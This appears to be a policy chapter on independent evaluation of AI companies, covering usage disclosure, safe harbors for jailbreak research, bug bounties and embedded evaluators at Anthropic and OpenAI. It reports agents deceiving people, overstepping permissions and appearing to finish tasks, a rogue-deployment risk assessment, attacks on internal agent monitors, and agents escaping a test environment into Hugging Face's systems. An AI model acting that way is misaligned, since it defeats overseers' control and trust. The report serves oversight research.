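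The other two teams had only early results. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This correlation doesn't show whether Claude's warmth improved people's mood or cheerful people drew warmer replies. METR compared the time people actually took on tasks with Claude's estimates of how long those tasks would take without AI. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

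Nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster, so wrong labels are hard to catch. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams could not do the same because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people in that collection use chatbots more casually than Claude's users do. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data.

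When a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even without a basis for it, such as naming a problem in an ordinary exchange. Claude also tends to describe problems in strong terms, and may label a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". In an earlier check of topics only, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their cluster. Anthropic warns against citing that check to support judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the Oxford team studied.

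Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. The problem is clearest for rare harms, where false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains dangerous medical advice, or 250 in a sample of 250,000. If Claude recognises all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will report about 2,750 cases, eleven times the true number. A larger sample would not help, because it would reduce only the sampling error, which is already about 12% of the true rate and far smaller than the error from false alarms. To correct the figure, someone would have to read some of the flagged conversations, which the system's privacy rules do not allow.

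### Use before release

Usage studies of public products leave out a developer's use of its own models. METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company can use it. METR gives three ways:

- Someone could steal the weights, which is possible from the moment they exist.
- Employees could misuse the model, with nobody outside the company aware of what it can do.
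- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to other computers.

Testing shortly before release is too late to prevent any of these, but METR still considers it necessary to protect against misuse by customers. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and that they publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and managing the risks of internal use. It also asks for stronger whistleblower protection, to give the public some assurance that companies follow these policies.

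A company's internal use of a model changes what counts as an exposure in a risk estimate, because the people at risk may never have used the model. The number of employees who use it is also a poor measure of risk if each of them runs a hundred AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. An evaluator would need to know how many agents are running, what they work on, which computers they can reach and how the company monitors them.

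METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress.

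METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to complete them or appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

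The terms gave METR more independence than its earlier agreements, some of which had required companies' approval before it could publish. This time companies received a draft a week before publication but could not veto it. Even so, METR says that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability, and explains why:

- Any company could withdraw, without public notice, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
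- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

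Companies' right to leave unannounced makes the result harder to generalise. A company with alarming internal records would have had the most reason to leave this way, so readers cannot assume the four participants are typical of the industry. They also cannot tell which of the four had the weakest protections. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models, so a company can put pressure on it without offering money.

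METR still obtained information that no test of a public product could have provided. It assessed each company as a whole over a period, instead of one model at its release, and plans to do so again in late 2026. Repeating the assessment matters because the report came out about nine weeks after the period it covers, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

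### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs, so companies have good reason not to publish conversations. Most of the seven items in deployment disclosure require only counts, and the pilot suggests that companies can share counts safely. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the data it planned to release. The researchers could not identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

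Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially. This would protect people better but hide more of the rare events that matter in a risk assessment. With a minimum of 100 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a harm that occurs in fewer than 1 in 2,500 conversations would usually disappear or merge into a broader cluster. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, such a harm could occur in up to 40,000 of them. The company could reduce the problem by analysing a larger sample, since the minimum is a fixed number and not a share of the sample. This would take more computing power, and false alarms would remain.

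Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold total volumes than customer lists. Competitors could learn from both, but a developer can round its volumes and publish them a few months late. The evaluator in the earlier example knew only that a system handled between 10 million and 1 billion conversations a day, a hundredfold range. A figure rounded to one significant digit would narrow that range to less than twofold. The developer could also publish its customers' sectors without naming the customers. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and still do business. But Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information than consumers do, so IBM may gain more from openness than a company that mainly serves the public.

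Delaying disclosure is harder to justify for incidents, because people may still be getting hurt, but it makes sense when a report would teach others how to repeat an attack. METR similarly thinks developers need not always announce a model's capabilities immediately, just as researchers need not announce a software flaw the moment they find it. While a company holds back the details of an incident, it can still publish what people attempted and how often, as Anthropic did for most of the misuse in its pilot. This gives evaluators much of the information they need to estimate risk without helping attackers much.

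Some information is too sensitive to publish even in rounded or delayed form, such as a named customer's incident records or the details of a company's internal monitoring. Companies can still show it to an evaluator or regulator in confidence. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure, which cannot by itself create the trust that public information does. METR's experience suggests that confidential disclosure would be more useful to the public if evaluators were free to publish their conclusions without the company's approval and said whenever a company had withdrawn or removed something. METR was free to publish its conclusions without approval, but it agreed to limits on disclosing what had been withdrawn or removed.

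For the mental-health app, the developer and its customer could publish the number of users in each age group, the languages they use, the safeguards in place and the number of serious incidents each quarter. To check the incident count, an evaluator could read the conversations behind those incidents in confidence, with the users' consent or after someone had removed identifying details.

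## Permission to test without the developer's invitation

Anyone with an account on a public chatbot can ask it how to make a weapon and see whether it refuses. The company's terms of service usually forbid such requests, whatever the reason for making them. A researcher can therefore have black-box access to a model without permission to run the tests that matter most for severe harms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe how this deters researchers and propose a remedy. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.)

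### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions for public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the largest number at Midjourney. They withhold most details to protect the researchers. The only example they name is Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or refund after he reported that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account.

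A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. A company might argue that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, violates one of these laws, though Longpre and colleagues say the law on such attacks is complicated. They mention legal action against software security researchers, and OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to build its copyright case. They give no example of an AI developer suing a safety researcher, so the evidence for suspensions is stronger than the evidence for lawsuits.

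In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

Longpre et al. report, based on informal discussions with colleagues, that researchers postpone tests, choose milder ones or share their findings only with people they know. The discussions left out anyone who had given up on the research, so we cannot tell from them how many tests never took place. But if researchers mostly avoid offensive or dangerous material, public evidence will be scarcest for the most harmful failures.

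### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary commitments. The first, a *legal safe harbor*, is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The company also waives the terms that forbid their tests and, if someone else sues them, says publicly that they acted in good faith. The second, a *technical safe harbor*, is a commitment to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal, and to restore any account suspended by mistake. A researcher with only the legal promise could still lose their account in the middle of a study.

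In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid harming users, disrupting the service or destroying data;
- stop testing if they come across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

Anyone could claim the protection, but they would have to show afterwards that they had met the conditions. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company should not have sole discretion over who acted in good faith, because it could then deny a critic protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends protection against lawsuits and suspensions, and notes that companies can offer it by contract without waiting for a law.

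The promise covers civil claims but not crimes, and no company can change that. In some places it is a crime to make an image generator produce certain material, even as a test, so researchers who study child sexual abuse images would need a government to protect them from prosecution.

When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in early 2024, none had a full safe harbor for research on model behaviour. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, and kept sole discretion to decide whether research was done in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let users appeal against enforcement decisions. After reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research"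 and "academic model safety research", but the researchers still found the scope unclear.

### The rules in 2026

Anthropic still separates security research from research on model behaviour. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith security research, but the policy excludes red teaming of its models. The May 2026 terms of its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, also put jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic invites people in both documents to report jailbreaks by email, but neither document clearly extends the legal promise to the testing needed to find them. Under both, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

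OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but not jailbreaks in general. An older version of OpenAI's bounty terms promised safe harbor for research on "model issues", but the March announcement does not mention legal protection.

Both companies do authorise some people to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many prompts, if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free use of a test copy with the same model and filters as Anthropic's latest public system. They must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI also selects applicants for its GPT-5.6 biological bounty and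 has them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Someone who wants to test these companies' models for jailbreaks can therefore either join a bounty and accept confidentiality, or test without clear permission and stay free to publish. Confidential results help the developer fix its system but do little to help anyone else judge the risk. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes OpenAI for not revealing which reports it accepts. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether low payouts mean that its systems are robust, that few people are looking or that it judges reports strictly.

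In January 2026, HackerOne tried to set a common standard by announcing a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if others sue them. The announcement does not mention account suspensions. HackerOne names Anthropic among the companies that rely on it, but Anthropic's May terms, published on HackerOne's site, do not mention the safe harbor.

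### Flaws that several developers share

A prompt that breaks one model often breaks others. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, shared rules of engagement for testers, and a way to send each report to every affected developer, possibly through a coordinating centre.

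In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and built one that can send the same report to many recipients. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the researcher had accessed it, both of which developers need to reproduce a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

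FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and ends, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the answers determine which other questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The researcher can download the finished report or send it to chosen developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so attackers cannot steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

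Longpre and colleagues say that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software. A researcher who finds a software flaw typically reports it privately, gives the company about 90 days to release a patch, and then publishes. Established coordinators, such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, handle flaws that affect several companies. AI developers could adopt much of this system.

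The comparison fails when a developer can't fix a flaw completely without side effects. Blocking one jailbreak can leave many rewordings that still work, and training the model to refuse more often can make it refuse harmless requests too. If 90 days pass without a fix, publishing the prompt helps attackers, but withholding the finding leaves users unaware of the risk. A researcher could publish the failure rate and the kind of harm without the prompt, though other researchers would then struggle to check the result.

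Software bounties also suit flaws that someone can reproduce reliably and fix individually. To qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent has to work at least half the time. An attack that works 1% of the time would not qualify, but it would succeed about 10,000 times if agents read a million pages containing it. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model that makes twice as many mistakes in Somali as in French may have no such fix, although the difference matters a great deal in a risk estimate. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and false statements from its policy for CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

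### Programmes and models by invitation

Some developers run researcher access programmes, which offer free or discounted use of a model and sometimes special permissions. Free credits help because large tests are expensive, but a researcher whose project is forbidden by the developer's terms also needs an exemption.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers and found that they act as gatekeepers. A developer can favour projects that match its own priorities or pose less of a threat to its business. Longpre and colleagues (2024) report that applicants often heard nothing back, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped. They suggest that part of the problem may be too few staff to handle applications. OpenAI also selects and commissions a network of outside red teamers. CyberScoop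 reports that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

Selecting which researchers get access can distort the evidence even if all of them are honest. A developer worried about biological weapons may accept ten projects on that subject and none on bad advice to teenagers. The published studies would contain a lot of evidence about the first risk and none about the second, and readers could not tell that anyone had applied to study the second. Longpre and colleagues want developers to publish their selection criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

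A restricted release prevents ordinary researchers from testing the model. Only vetted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, for example, and tests of the public Claude Fable 5 cannot show how Mythos 5 handles the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's safeguards intercept. A safe harbor would not help, because outsiders have no Mythos 5 account to protect.

Customers who have access may face limits on what they can share. Quartz (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its Mythos model in cybersecurity, at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, software maintainers and the public, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Sharing should help people fix the software flaws the partners find, but it is a poor substitute for independent tests of the model,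 because Anthropic chose the partners and they joined to use the model for security work.

Restricting a model's release can reduce risk because fewer people can misuse it. It can also make the model harder to assess, because the public depends on the developer, its partners and invited evaluators for evidence about how the model behaves.

### Prompts that look like misuse

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a public chatbot gives usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The researcher writes 500 requests, rewords each one to get past refusals and sends them all within a week. The company cannot tell from the prompts in its logs whether this is good-faith research or someone planning an attack, because that depends on the sender's purpose and what happens to the answers.

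Developers can object that attackers will claim to be researchers if doing so protects them from lawsuits and account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would not protect attackers, because anyone claiming it has to justify their conduct afterwards. This is a good answer for lawsuits, where a court has time to examine the evidence, but a weaker one for suspensions, which the company has to decide on while the requests are still arriving.

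For suspensions, they propose that researchers register before they start:

1. The researcher gives the company a name, an institution, the key that identifies the account, the sensitive topics and a timetable.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend it.
3. If there is one, they check that the institution is a recognised one, that the prompts match the stated topics and dates, and that the researcher has not broken the disclosure rules.
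4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within perhaps 30 days.

Alternatively, universities and nonprofits could vet researchers, give them access through the institution's keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the institutions, to stop developers from picking only friendly ones.

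The researcher in the example would probably keep the account under either arrangement, and an attacker would need to deceive an institution as well as the company. But Southen, an artist with no university affiliation, might fail the first check in step 3, and a researcher who followed an unexpected finding into a new topic could fail the second. The company would also learn from the registration who is testing and what they are looking for, so a dishonest company could give those accounts better answers. An independent body could reduce this danger by holding the registrations and revealing one only when the company flags that researcher's account.

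Companies would also have to decide what a registered account is exempt from. If they switch off its filters, the researcher is no longer testing the system that the public uses. If they exempt the account only from suspension, the filters stay in place but one safeguard is still missing. Suppose a company normally suspends an account after 20 flagged prompts, and finding a jailbreak takes 200 such prompts. The researcher could find it with one account, while an attacker would need about ten. The researcher should report the number of attempts along with the result, and the company should disclose roughly when it suspends accounts.

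Anthropic's jailbreak bounty suggests a simpler way to recognise authorised testers. Participants send their prompts to a separate test copy, so Anthropic can tell their requests from an attacker's without judging the wording. It could offer the same copy to registered researchers and replace the ban on publishing with a fixed delay. It would still have to decide whom to admit, and a delay would work badly for jailbreaks that Anthropic cannot fix.

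## Evaluators who work inside the company

Researchers who test a public product see only what its customers see. In *embedded evaluation*, external evaluators work inside the developer's company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and usually to some of its staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

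In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing only the finished model misses too much. Apollo agrees with METR that a model can be dangerous before its release, and adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose long before the model was finished, and Apollo thinks no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its point about procedures is hard to dispute, since nobody can learn how a company monitors its agents by querying a model.

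Embedded evaluators can work under very different conditions. Four terms matter most:

- what they may see, such as models in training, source code, logs and internal messages;
- whom they may speak to, and whether the company has to approve the conversation;
- what they may publish, and what the company may remove first, which is its *redaction right*;
- who selects them and who pays them.

Generous terms in one area don't make up for strict terms in another. An evaluator who can read every internal message but needs approval to publish may help the developer a great deal and tell the public nothing. If the company picks which employees an evaluator can speak to, the evaluator may never hear about the problem, even with full freedom to publish.

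### Reviewing the company's own report

Document review requires the least access. The evaluator reads a company's risk assessment and some of the evidence behind it, then judges whether the argument is sound. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers knew what the public version left out.

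In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

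METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Readers who saw only the conclusion would have missed that Anthropic's argument was not a good reason to believe it.

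Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR wrote the updated version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it also published the original and recommends it to readers. Publishing both versions keeps the criticism public even after a company corrects its report.

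Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems can produce their own evidence, while a document reviewer depends on what the company has chosen to collect. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which a document review could have missed even if neither company was hiding anything.

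### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into Hugging Face's systems, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) recounts. METR and Redwood then investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published their findings in August.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. On the original schedule, they would probably have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set. They noticed these gaps because something was visibly missing, but investigators might not notice if a company left out a whole category of records.

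The investigators could read the agents' actions and written reasoning, but they could not query the main model involved. This meant they could not change one condition, such as the wording of the task, and see whether the model would repeat the behaviour. Transcripts are enough to reconstruct an incident, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a similar one is, because that depends on how the model behaves in situations that have not yet come up.

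OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced what they wrote and what they cut.

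This worry is reasonable, since nothing obliged OpenAI to invite them. But the criticisms in the report are probably well founded, because they survived a process that favoured leaving them out. The absence of a particular criticism is weaker evidence that OpenAI did nothing wrong on that point.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

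NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
3. Those in the third have similar rights to publish, and access close to an employee's.

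METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

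News reports differ on how Anthropic treats customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture. NDTV says these are off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as grounds for redaction. The difference matters especially for architecture, because an evaluator who may read about a design but not describe it can still consider it when judging risk.

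Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for the daily work, but unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its evaluator, and no law requires it to keep METR on.

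The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic needs a way to find out whether a new evaluator can keep secrets. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be lenient with the company during the trial, and a reader of a first-tier report can't tell whether it was.

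### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed assessment any outsider had made of research inside a leading AI company. The report examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, how much of any acceleration is due to AI, and whether some bottleneck will soon stop it. The answers matter because a developer whose models speed up the development of their successors may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

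The assessment began before Anthropic set up its tiers and ran under different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only a few narrow categories. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work was separate from the embedded evaluators. The redactions in the November report are therefore not a fair guide to what METR can publish from the third tier.

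METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the material it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, the amount of code each team wrote, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

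METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

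The figure depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, it may also overstate real improvement.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the rate of improvement has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff using the newest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal, a figure reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff put little effort into answering these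 polls, and faster coding does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

A companion review shows more clearly what inside access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version shown to METR. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

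The public statement, though not false, gave readers a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's own staff had. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing from outside the company would not have revealed the difference between the public picture and the staff's.

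### What a redacted report can still tell a reader

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose this and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below compares METR's main conclusions with the public evidence for each.

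| METR's conclusion | What a reader has to go on |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Published estimates, based partly on scores for models that outsiders can't test |
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The benchmark estimates, and METR's judgement of redacted evidence |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | Interviews and surveys that METR calls hard to interpret, and its judgement of redacted evidence |
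| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Mostly METR's judgement, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

The first conclusion is the easiest to assess and the last is the hardest. METR itself was not confident in the last one, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

For the rest, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, which is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how easily METR could have been misled. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has caused most of the acceleration. If METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the report should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. If the reader instead suspects that Anthropic steered METR towards the conclusion, so that METR would reach it 60% of the time even when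 it is false, the estimate should rise only to 57%.

There is some reason to trust METR. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and again in the companion review, so it doesn't endorse whatever the company publishes. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But Anthropic supplied nearly all the data, and two of its researchers worked closely with METR on the analysis. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress, although the finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

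The redactions don't show whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less confident in METR's conclusions. METR seems to thezvi to be implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, but METR's wording gives this reading less support. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

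McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that METR was worried about. This is a strong argument for withholding a training technique, but it is less convincing for the detailed description of the data METR had access to, which Anthropic also redacted, leaving only a summary. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

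### OpenAI's four pilots

After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It described the access as "deep" in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and President Trump.

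Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out what they will investigate: whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can look at code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

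METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

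Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will start in early December and stay for six weeks. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, and to the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

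**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability and will study models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says this looks much like contract work. The work is probably useful for making models safer, but it isn't designed to show the public whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

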